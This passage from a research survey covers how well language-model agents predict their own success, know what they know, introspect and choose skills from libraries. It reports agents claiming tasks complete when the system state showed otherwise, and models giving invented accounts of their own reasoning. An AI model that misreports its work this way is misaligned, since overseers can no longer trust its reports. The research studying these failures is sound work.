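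| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after hunting for bugs | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after hunting for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

After reading the finished patch, the judges predicted success rates more than twice the true rate for every model, and more than three times for Gemini. Before the work began, Gemini's judge estimated a 99% chance of success on average, so its estimates could vary little between riskier and safer tasks.

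Discrimination was weak, and a hundred tasks were too few to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval for AUROC before the work was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. Among the intervals that Kaddour and colleagues report, only Claude's after the bug hunt lies entirely above chance, with a lower bound of 0.51.

All three models were slightly worse at telling successes from failures with the patch than without it, even though a patch can reveal mistakes that no one could have foreseen. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from what makes the task hard. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success, noting that the right internal name for the setting would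 be hard to find without outside documentation. After reading a tidy patch, the judge raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

To counter this effect, Kaddour and colleagues had the judge look for bugs before giving its estimate. On a task from the library catalogue OpenLibrary, the ordinary judge saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting judge traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%, and that patch failed too. Across the hundred tasks, bug-hunting reduced overconfidence for all three models but cost about twice as much per task ($0.52 against $0.23).

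A prompt that merely made the judge gloomier would also have reduced overconfidence, because most of the patches failed. The way to tell the difference is to compare how far the estimates fell for good patches and for bad ones. For GPT they fell by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so the prompt added no information. An operator could have done better by rescaling the ordinary estimates, which cut the calibration error to 0.01, against 0.30 with the bug hunt. (A judge that answered 35% every time would score about as well.)

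For the other two models, the estimates fell further on bad patches than on good ones, by 18 points against 5 for Gemini and by 16 against 8 for Claude. We would expect this if the judge had found real faults, and the OpenLibrary case shows how that can happen. But the differences could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09). The bug hunt is worth using where missing a failure would have serious consequences, but nobody has yet shown that it improves a model's ability to tell good patches from bad ones.

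### Why confidence rises in one study and falls in the other

Kaddour and colleagues also had the judge read the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, ten points below the true success rate. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Barkan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the confidence of Claude Sonnet models rose during a task.

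Falling confidence was no more informative than rising confidence. At every checkpoint, the average estimates for tasks that would succeed and tasks that would fail were within five points. Claude's estimates fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Only Gemini's discrimination improved across the checkpoints, from 0.49 to 0.64.

The studies differ most obviously in who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whose context included its plan and earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer, and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and if there were signs of confusion. Fixing an error gives the agent a reason to raise its estimate, but an observer reading the same record still sees that there was an error.

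Claude's average estimate of the chance of success rose from 17% when it judged work three-quarters of the way through to 61% when it judged the complete patch, although the tasks and their outcomes were the same. Most of the work wasn't good, so Claude can't have become more confident just by recognizing good work. It seems instead to have treated unfinished work as failing and finished work as successful. The same habit could make an agent more confident as it sees its own solution near completion.

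The studies also used different models (Sonnet and Opus) and different benchmarks (SWE-bench Pro is much harder than SWE-bench Verified), and 70 numbered tool calls do not correspond to quarters of a run. To isolate the effect of who is asked, researchers would need to have both the worker and an onlooker judge the same runs at the same points.

An agent asked to predict its own success doesn't always grow more optimistic as it works. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 household tasks in simulated rooms. In each round, the agent listed the requirements it expected to have met by the end and gave its confidence that the list was exactly right. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for instance by making the agent drop what it was holding.

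Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, which brought them closer to the truth, but even their assessments after the task were generally too favourable. Revisions made the forecasts much more accurate on average, but the models changed their forecast from one report to the next only one time in eight. When they kept it, they were nearly always predicting complete success.

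The agents' main trouble was noticing what had just happened. One agent told to eat bread picked up an aubergine, ate it, and reported progress with 96% confidence. Another picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. When the simulator made it drop the mop, it reported, again with 99% confidence, that nothing had changed. Such mistakes also affected the agents' forecasts. All eight models became more confident of the final outcome after reporting progress, even when there had been none, although false reports raised their confidence by less.

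This could plausibly also explain the Sonnet models' rising confidence, since an agent that counts activity as progress will grow more confident the more it does. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar failure in agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. They attribute it to the agents not checking their claims against the world.

### Hard tasks and doomed attempts

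In Yang and colleagues' study, confidence scores separated right forecasts from wrong ones quite well. For forecasts made before the task, AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87, well above the values for SWE-bench Pro. The two sets of values are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted a forecast as right when a model correctly predicted its own failure. Their tasks also ranged from waving a hand to chains of household chores, which makes it easy to see which ones are likely to go wrong.

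*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures how well a model's confidence predicts which tasks it tends to succeed on and, separately, which attempts at the same task will succeed. Two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, attempted each task repeatedly in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Their confidence over the opening steps distinguished tasks they tended to complete from tasks they tended to fail, with an AUROC of about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. Between attempts at the same task, AUROC at the first step was 0.53 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger.

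Chance performance at the first step is understandable, since the attempts have barely diverged. Later steps provide more evidence, but over the whole run the within-task figure rose only to about 0.65 for both models. A rule that used only the step number, giving every later step a lower score than every earlier one, reached 0.75 for one model and 0.68 for the other. An agent that is still working after many steps is more likely to be stuck, and the models' confidence reflected this less well than the step number did.

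Small untrained models may be unusually poor at this, but the distinction applies to all the results on forecasts made before a task. A model can achieve a high AUROC across varied tasks by recognising which ones are hard for models in general. That is enough for an agent to decide which tasks to accept, but not when to abandon an attempt that has gone wrong.

Miscalibration is easier to correct. When Yang and colleagues rescaled each model's stated confidence with a simple curve, the calibration error fell for all eight models. Training can also improve a model's estimates, but *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found that, outside the training material, the trained confidence followed the consistency of a model's answers instead of their accuracy.

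### Models that claim too little

Two studies from late 2026 found the opposite error. One of them, *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns backtesting, in which a forecaster tests a method by predicting past events. The test is worthless if the model has already learned what happened. People who run such tests sometimes ask the model what it knows, so the paper introduces a benchmark, FinDendro, to check whether the model's answers can be trusted.

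FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. In one question format, the model picks the right value from a few candidates. In another, each candidate appears twice, once with a claim to know the value and once with an admission of guessing. The researchers scored accuracy on only 1,340 of the facts, excluding those a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, so that easy guesses would not pass as knowledge. Chance accuracy on these 1,340 facts is about 27%.

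GPT-5 answered 76% of these correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it did not know. In one case, it said it did not know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then offered the correct figure, $55.51, as a guess.

The headline gap is somewhat too wide, because the 38% covers all 2,226 facts and the 76% covers only the 1,340. The paper's breakdown by period implies that GPT-5 claimed knowledge of about 45% of the 1,340 facts. The gap is then about 31 points, which is still large.

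Part of the remaining gap may come from the meaning of "know". Someone who remembers that Intel traded in the mid-fifties can rule out some of the candidates, and may recognise the right one, while truthfully denying that she knows the price to the cent. If so, the gap should be widest where the values are most precise, as it was for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time and claimed knowledge 5% of the time. For interest-rate decisions, where the only options are a rise, a cut or no change, the gaps were small for all four of the larger models compared. When GPT-5 did say it knew a fact, it was right 95% of the time.

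Wording also strongly affects the claims. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict a value, it claimed prior knowledge 39% of the time. When they told it to answer as if on a date before the event, the claims fell to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction changed what the model said about its knowledge but left the knowledge in place. An experimenter who treated those denials as a measure of self-monitoring would conclude that GPT-5 was almost completely unaware of what it knew.

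Other models overclaimed. Llama-3.3-70B did so slightly, while two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but were right on fewer than 40%.

Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked current models to estimate their overall capability as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI describes as combining many benchmarks into a single scale. In these quick experiments, recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap one, gave similar estimates.

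Variengien then gave models free access to the web and a programming environment so that they could test their own abilities. The models' estimates of those abilities barely changed. Most of the change came from models working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must be among those released later. Variengien suggests that models form their picture of themselves largely from text about older AI systems and retain little from the many hard tasks they solved in training.

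However, an index score is an odd thing to ask a model for. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October 2026, but that number means nothing without other models' scores, and a model's training data may end before its closest rivals appear. A model could therefore know exactly which programs it can repair and still misjudge its score. The fact that the models learned so little from testing themselves is more revealing, since solving a series of hard problems gives some reason to revise a low opinion of one's ability.

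### Has the error changed direction?

The studies that found overconfidence in programming appeared by February 2026, and those that found underestimation appeared in October and December, which suggests that models have shifted from overconfidence to underestimation. But GPT-4o, released in 2024, made both errors. It was overconfident on SWE-bench Verified, and on FinDendro it was right about 50% of the facts while claiming to know 20% (about 29% on the facts used to score accuracy).

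Newer models still overestimate their success at particular tasks. The models that Yang and colleagues tested in November 2026 were overconfident before, during and after the work. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores that agents predicted for themselves on long, specialised tasks with their actual scores. The agents were overconfident on average, but less so when they had more information.

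The questions better explain the difference. "Will you fix this bug?" invites an answer based on an imagined solution, which usually seems to work. "Do you know this share price?" invites one based on what a language model could be expected to remember, and "How capable are you?" invites one based on what people have written about such models. The model can answer the last two without examining the specific case, and its training text contains many statements that AI systems are limited.

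Task difficulty also affects how overconfident a model appears. Agents succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which left far more room to predict too high than too low. A judge that gave every task a 60% chance of success would look badly overconfident there and underconfident on a benchmark with a 90% success rate. If a new model looks less overconfident, a researcher would have to rule out that it is just better at the tasks before concluding that it estimates its chances more cautiously.

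One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would give a current model 100 tasks, ask for its chance of success on each, and then ask how many of the 100 it expects to solve and how it compares with other models. If the model added up its own forecasts, their sum would match the total it expected. If the forecasts added up to 80 successes but it expected only 50, it would be using different sources for the two judgements, and an operator would need to know which one its decisions follow. Barkan and colleagues' results suggest that decisions follow the estimate for the task at hand, which is the one that is still too high.

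## What a model's confidence is based on

An agent estimating its chance of fixing a bug could rely on at least three things. One is its own state, such as whether a single solution stands out or several seem equally plausible. Another is how the task looks, since long problems full of symbols tend to be hard. A third is what it has read about the abilities of AI models. All three can produce the same estimate, but they lead to different errors. An agent that judges by appearances will be overconfident about hard tasks that look easy, while one that relies on its reading will tend to estimate the abilities of older models rather than its own.

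Anyone can look at the task or read about AI models, so only the agent's own state could give it an advantage over an outside observer. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, counts a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. If a different model could predict the agent's success equally well from the bug report, the agent's own forecast might be accurate, but it would not show introspection.

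### Why a fluent self-report proves little

Language models readily give descriptions of how they think that are often convincing. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, argues that this is a reason to distrust the descriptions. Models are trained on a large share of everything people have written, including many accounts of introspection, and their training rewards plausible and pleasing answers. They can therefore produce a convincing account from memory without introspecting.

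Researchers can sometimes check a model's account of how it reached an answer against the computation it performed. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes two such checks on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model multiplied 5 by the square root of 0.64 and rounded down, it correctly reported the steps it had used. When it added 36 and 59, it got the right answer partly through an internal mechanism that responds to sums near 92, but the steps it reported were invented. Readers can't tell from such a report alone whether it is accurate.

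A model's report about itself may be correct without involving introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not count a model's account of how it produced a piece of creative writing as introspection. Models can estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their choice of words is, but they can do so by reading what they have just written, and someone else could make the same guess from the same text. Song and colleagues used temperature tasks to show that models can seem to introspect under a looser definition while failing to meet their stricter one.

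Models' self-reports are unreliable even about simple facts. When Variengien asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models to identify themselves without a system prompt, they named the right family but did not correctly identify their version or whether they were the large or small model in the range. In an ordinary chat, the system prompt contains this information, so a model that identifies itself correctly may only be repeating it.

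### Letting the model hand over the question

Psychologists can't ask animals for self-reports, so they give an animal a memory or perception task of varying difficulty and let it decline some trials. If it declines mostly the trials it would have failed, it may be sensing its own uncertainty. Ackerman adapted this approach for 17 models released in 2024 and 2025.

Each model first took a baseline test to establish which questions it could answer. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The model then played the Delegate Game, which Ackerman describes, with a simulated teammate. It saw which of 50 earlier questions the teammate had got right. For each new question, it could answer or delegate to the teammate, and the aim was to maximise the team's correct answers.

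Suppose a model can answer 50 of 100 questions, and its teammate has a 60% chance of answering each one correctly. If the model delegated every question, the team would average 60. If it delegated 50 at random, they would average 55. If it kept exactly the 50 it could answer, the teammate would get about 30 of the rest right, and they would average 80. So recognizing that the teammate is better isn't enough to score above 60, because the model also has to identify which questions to keep.

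A model could also choose well by judging how hard the questions look. To remove this effect, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables are related after accounting for others. The controls included the question's subject, its length, its share of non-alphabetic characters and, for GPQA, human ratings of difficulty. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

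After these adjustments, many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly in the baseline test. But the highest partial correlation was 0.3, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation the controls left unexplained, and few models showed the effect on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better.

Whether a baseline answer was right is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can guess correctly or be sure of a wrong answer. Ackerman therefore also measured how widely the model spread its probabilities over the multiple-choice options in the baseline test. This spread correlated with delegation at nearly 0.5 for the best model. The models apparently had some internal signal of uncertainty and acted on it, but the signal predicted correctness poorly. The probability of a model's top answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC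 of 0.5 to 0.75.

The models also used their information badly. Some hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and the OpenAI models were almost always biased towards answering themselves. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Across all models and question sets, nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were similarly mismatched with performance. Surface cues often predicted a model's decisions at least as well as its own uncertainty did.

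Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above the better player's, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. This result matters most for an agent deciding when to call for help, because a correlation can show that self-knowledge affects a decision without showing that the decision is good.

The controls also mostly measure what is hard for people, so they do not rule out another explanation. A model might have learned that language models do badly at some kinds of question that people find easy, and could then delegate those questions correctly without consulting its own state. Ackerman acknowledges that training may have given some models this knowledge, but considers it unlikely to explain everything, since models from several companies succeeded, including on obscure facts that developers had little reason to prepare them for. A control for how often other models miss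 each question would help to settle this.

### Avoiding an answer the model can't see

The Delegate Game tests whether a model knows that it knows something, and Ackerman used the Second Chance Game to test whether it knows what it would say. The model sees a question from the baseline test and is told, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. It must then give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. To succeed, it must work out what it would normally say and avoid it.

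Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which he told them that their first response had been lost. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 50% after being told it was wrong. It would score 0.375, a gain of 30 percentage points out of a possible 80. The best models scored only about half of what perfect self-prediction would. Picking at random from four options would have changed the answer 75% of the time, more often than any of them did.

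The models were not picking at random, however, because their new answers were right more often than chance would predict when their baseline answers had been wrong. Most models also tended to switch to their second-ranked option, which suggests they were not simply choosing implausible answers. Some became more erratic in the game, so added noise could explain part of their success. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers in a way none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions.

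All three come from OpenAI, whose models were very reluctant to delegate. A model may therefore be able to anticipate its answer and still be poor at deciding whether to rely on it. The models also changed their answers more when they had been uncertain, which is odd because someone with a clear idea of what she would say should find it easy to say something else.

Ackerman concludes that language models have real but limited metacognition that depends heavily on context. Newer models tend to do better, which suggests that current agents might improve on these results, but these games involve single questions, not the long tasks on which agents have been overconfident.

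### Accuracy on familiar ground, consistency elsewhere

If models have a usable signal of uncertainty, training might teach them to report it. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, then examined what the predictions correlated with.

Accuracy here means the probability a model gives to the correct option. The researchers attached a small predictor to each model and adjusted the model's weights so that the predictor's output matched this probability. They tested it on topics left out of the training data. The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of the difference may come from how confidence was measured, because the untrained models had to write a percentage while the trained ones used the predictor.

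Much of the improvement came from a substitute for accuracy. Output consistency measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are, whether or not they favour the correct option:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, which is the sum of −p log p over the options. Consistency is 1 when the model puts everything on one option and 0 when it treats them all alike. These invented cases show how it differs from accuracy:

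| Case | Probability of the correct option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Holds a firm mistake | 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Torn between two options | 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Has no idea | 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Suppose a model assigns 97% probability to Canberra as the capital of Australia and 97% to Istanbul as the capital of Turkey. The second answer is wrong, because Turkey's capital is Ankara. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the probabilities, so it is the same for both questions, and a predictor that uses only consistency must give both answers the same confidence. Measuring consistency more precisely would not help, because the information that distinguishes the two cases is not in the probabilities the model assigns to possible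 answers.

This is close to what happened with medical questions. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model reliably chose the same wrong option on many of the questions it was predicted to get right. The predictor never gave a figure below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although the model's true accuracy was often lower.

Arithmetic showed the opposite pattern. The same model's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The held-out questions were easy multiplications, and the training data included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions, so the model could learn how well it did on very similar problems. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the predictions again followed consistency. Across all the data, predictions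 followed consistency more closely as questions became less like the training material.

Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to a first-person view, in which the model reads a property of its own state. Accuracy tracking is more like a third-person view, since anyone who watched the model answer enough arithmetic questions could learn where it goes wrong. Consistency tracking works on more kinds of questions, but it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Accuracy tracking can catch those mistakes, but only on familiar kinds of questions.

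An outsider could also measure consistency by asking the model the same question many times, but that would take more computation than a single forecast. Consistency tracking might therefore satisfy Song and colleagues' definition, provided that no other model could make equally good forecasts just by reading the question. A 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues gives some reason to think that models have an advantage in predicting their own answers. *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, by Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, recounts that two models learned from examples of the first model's answers, and the first model then predicted its own answers better than the second could.

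Consistency is still useful to an agent. A competent model is usually consistent because it is right, so consistency becomes a better guide as models improve. But if a coding agent firmly and wrongly believes that a function returns a sorted list, five fresh attempts could all contain the same bug, and their agreement would make the agent more confident. To find the mistake, the agent would need outside evidence that could expose it, such as the result of running the code or a record of similar failures.

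People may have the same limitation. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in their perceptual judgements reflected self-consistency more closely than accuracy. The result for language models comes from small models that answered factual questions without reasoning first. A larger model that can reason might detect contradictions between its beliefs.

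### Reporting and steering internal activity

Some researchers have tried to test directly whether models can access their internal states. Ji-An and colleagues borrowed neurofeedback, a method in which a person sees a score computed from her brain activity and tries to change it. For example, a person looking at pictures of spiders might try to lower a score that measures fear.

The researchers chose a direction in a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They measured how strongly sentences about moral and immoral behaviour activated that direction, and labelled each sentence 0 or 1 accordingly. Given a series of labelled sentences, the model had to label a new one. In another task, it had to write a sentence that would produce a given label.

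Llama-3.1-8B improved at both tasks as it saw more examples. It did best when the direction distinguished moral from immoral behaviour, and worse when the direction had no obvious meaning, particularly if it accounted for little of the variation in the model's activity. Its reports also fell well short of what an ideal observer of the activations could achieve. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

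Even that may be too generous, because if most of the sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts, a model can label the next kind act correctly without monitoring its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) argues that the earlier results do not rule out such superficial mechanisms. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates these mechanisms from real control, partly by using sentences that a different model chose. If the score still moves in the requested direction, the tested model's own choice of sentences can't be the reason. The paper found limited control.

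Some evidence also suggests that reports can depend on internal states. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that altered a model's internal state while leaving the text unchanged. The model's reports about its beliefs changed too, so they could not have depended on the text alone.

If the favourable results hold up, an agent could report some facts about its internal activity. This would help it judge its competence only if those facts included a sign that it was likely to fail. Consistency is a plausible candidate, because Yax and colleagues trained a predictor to detect it from the middle of the network. But the model itself may be unable to detect a signal that a specially trained predictor can find.

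### Injected concepts

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised another test, which Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares to neurosurgery. Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations on a control prompt (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026). He added the difference, which represented "all caps", to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and associated it with loudness or shouting.

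Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection had the right strength and location, and almost never reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends causally on the state it describes. The model must also detect the state internally, rather than infer it from its own output, and must represent the fact that it is in that state. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly, and stresses that the models still fail most of the time.

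A related experiment is closer to what an agent might need. Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's response where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that response, the model accepted the word as intentional. An agent with this ability might notice that someone had tampered with the record of its work, but it would not know from this whether the work was good.

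The main result has several possible explanations that don't involve introspection. Injections could make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, and this bias accounted for all the apparent detection in one small Llama model. The low rate of false alarms doesn't rule it out, because the bias would appear only during an injection. Lindsey ruled out several shortcuts for the Claude models, but Thompson and colleagues raise further objections. Models typically detected a concept only at two to four times its normal strength, so they may have been responding to an abnormally large signal. The injection could also make a model more likely to mention the concept, and answering "yes" would let it do so. In a pilot test, asking for a one-word answer significantly reduced detection.

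What a model has been told about AI also affects its reports. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reported only 0.3% of concept injections, although its internal activity contained clear signs of them. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its earlier denials were therefore a poor guide to what it could detect. The model was worse at identifying which of nine equally likely concepts had been injected. With the improved prompt, its answers provided 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of about 3.2 for perfect identification.

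Training can raise performance much further without giving a model a general ability to understand itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections. Thompson and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B to detect every injection and name 84% of the concepts. But the training transferred only to a limited extent to other tasks that should draw on the model's understanding of its own mind, such as controlling how strongly it represented a concept or saying whether an injected concept was a living thing.

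In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models and found the results "fairly messy". Other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. The strongest candidates for introspection are proprietary models whose activations only their developers can alter. Shiller argues that those developers must now show that their models are different.

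An agent that reliably detects injected concepts might still misjudge its work. An injection disturbs the model's normal activity, and the model can detect that disturbance. But when a coding agent firmly and wrongly believes that a function returns a sorted list, its activations may show nothing unusual.

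## Recognising and choosing a skill from a library

Matching a request to a skill's description should be easier for an agent than predicting its own success. But a skill helps only if the agent considers using one, picks the right one, opens it and follows it. An experimenter who counts only completed tasks can't tell which of these steps failed.

Early evidence on choosing skills was encouraging. In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs* (2024), Didolkar and colleagues studied two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), they prompted a model to name the skill each problem needed. This is a first-order judgement, despite the word "metacognitive" in the study's title, because the skill a problem needs doesn't depend on who is solving it. The model also made up the skill names itself, whereas an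 agent using a library has to find a match among descriptions other people wrote, of which there may be hundreds.

### Two hundred skills and one answer

Li tested this harder version in January 2026, using artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills from areas such as mathematics, coding and translation. Each request called for one particular skill. The prompt listed every skill with a short description, and the model had to reply with only the identifier of the skill it chose. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly more than 90% of the time from libraries of up to about 20 skills, but only about 20% of the time from libraries of 200.

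Li fitted a curve to the results:

accuracy = α / (1 + (N / κ)^γ)

Here N is the number of skills, α is the accuracy in a small library, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply accuracy falls. For both models α was about 0.97. GPT-4o-mini had a κ of 91.8 and a γ of 1.72, while GPT-4o had a κ of 83.5 and a γ of 1.56. With GPT-4o-mini's values, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90% for 20 skills, 72% for 50, 45% for 100 and 20% for 200.

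Li calls this a phase transition, meaning that accuracy holds steady up to a critical library size and then drops sharply. The fitted curve looks more gradual, with accuracy falling 27 points between 50 and 100 skills and another 25 between 100 and 200. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Router Within*, cite a separate study in which accuracy fell with the logarithm of library size, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount.

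Similar descriptions caused many of the errors. Li gave some skills lookalikes that did a different job, such as a skill for averaging numbers next to one for adding them. Both models always chose correctly from 20 distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points when ten of the 20 were lookalikes. With ten skills and two lookalikes for each, GPT-4o was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%. A long list is therefore hard partly because it is more likely to contain similar skills. The fitted curve accounts only for the number of skills, so a κ of about 90 describes Li's mixture of skills, not a fixed limit of the models.

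Models chose skills more accurately when they chose in stages. Li sorted libraries of 60 to 120 skills into groups of three, and the model picked a group, then a skill within it. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from about 45% to about 84%, and GPT-4o's from about 63% to 72%. The model never had to compare more than 40 groups at once, and the groups did not sound alike. However, the three skills in a group were near-synonyms, such as "Calculate Sum", "Compute Total" and "Sum Numbers", and Li counted only one of them as correct, even when another would have done the job. These figures therefore probably understate how often models find a usable skill, with or without stages.

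Both models date from 2024, and newer ones cope with much longer lists. A more lasting limitation is that Li required the models to choose a skill, whereas an agent at work can fail to choose one and carry on without it.

### Opening a skill and following it

For *SKILL-USE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) selected 79 skills from more than 100,000 public ones and wrote 177 tasks for them in nine areas, including databases, security and document processing. Under progressive disclosure, the agent had to decide for itself whether to open the skill.

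To attribute an agent's behaviour to a skill, the researchers needed requirements that a good model would not meet without the skill. For example, any competent programmer might limit how many requests a web service accepts, but a skill might require a separate limit for each user, at a particular threshold. The researchers hid each skill from a strong model and dropped every requirement that the model still met. They then scored the record of each run against a hidden checklist with an average of 7.4 items.

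The benchmark has three measures. Trigger is 1 if the agent opens the relevant skill and 0 if it doesn't. Compliance is the weighted share of the skill's prescribed steps that the agent carries out, and boundary is the weighted share of its prohibitions that the agent respects. The overall score combines them:

score = trigger × (0.7 × compliance + 0.3 × boundary)

Suppose an agent opens the skill, carries out 60% of the steps and respects three of four equally weighted prohibitions. It scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.65. It would score zero if it did the same work without opening the skill.

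Han and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In the table, "score if opened" is the average score across runs where the agent opened the skill.

| Model | Claude Code: trigger rate | Claude Code: score if opened | Claude Code: overall | Codex: trigger rate | Codex: score if opened | Codex: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.972 | 0.654 | 0.613 | 0.966 | 0.556 | 0.503 |
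| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.966 | 0.637 | 0.599 | 0.836 | 0.655 | 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.940 | 0.660 | 0.597 | 0.881 | 0.654 | 0.559 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.833 | 0.624 | 0.501 | 0.864 | 0.544 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.446 | 0.608 | 0.318 | 0.684 | 0.384 | 0.238 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.324 | 0.636 | 0.267 | 0.706 | 0.604 | 0.421 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.324 | 0.621 | 0.250 | 0.650 | 0.610 | 0.379 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.337 | 0.542 | 0.190 | 0.706 | 0.554 | 0.374 |

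No combination scored above 0.613. In every case, the models were better at avoiding forbidden actions than at completing the prescribed steps.

### Recognition against execution

The table can be used to test whether choosing is the bottleneck. If t is the trigger rate and s is the score when the skill is opened, the overall score should be t × s, because runs that never open the skill score zero. An agent that always opened the right skill, and followed it as well as it does now, would score s, a gain of s × (1 − t). An agent that opened skills as often as it does now, but followed them perfectly, would score t, a gain of t × (1 − s). Better recognition therefore raises the score more than better execution whenever s is greater than t.

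DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code opens the skill on 32% of tasks and scores 0.621 when it does. Perfect recognition would add 0.42 to its score, while perfect execution would add only 0.12. GPT-5.5 opens the skill on 97% of tasks and scores 0.654 when it does. Perfect recognition would add only 0.02 to its score, while perfect execution would add 0.34. The claim that poor choices hold agents back therefore fits DeepSeek here but not GPT-5.5.

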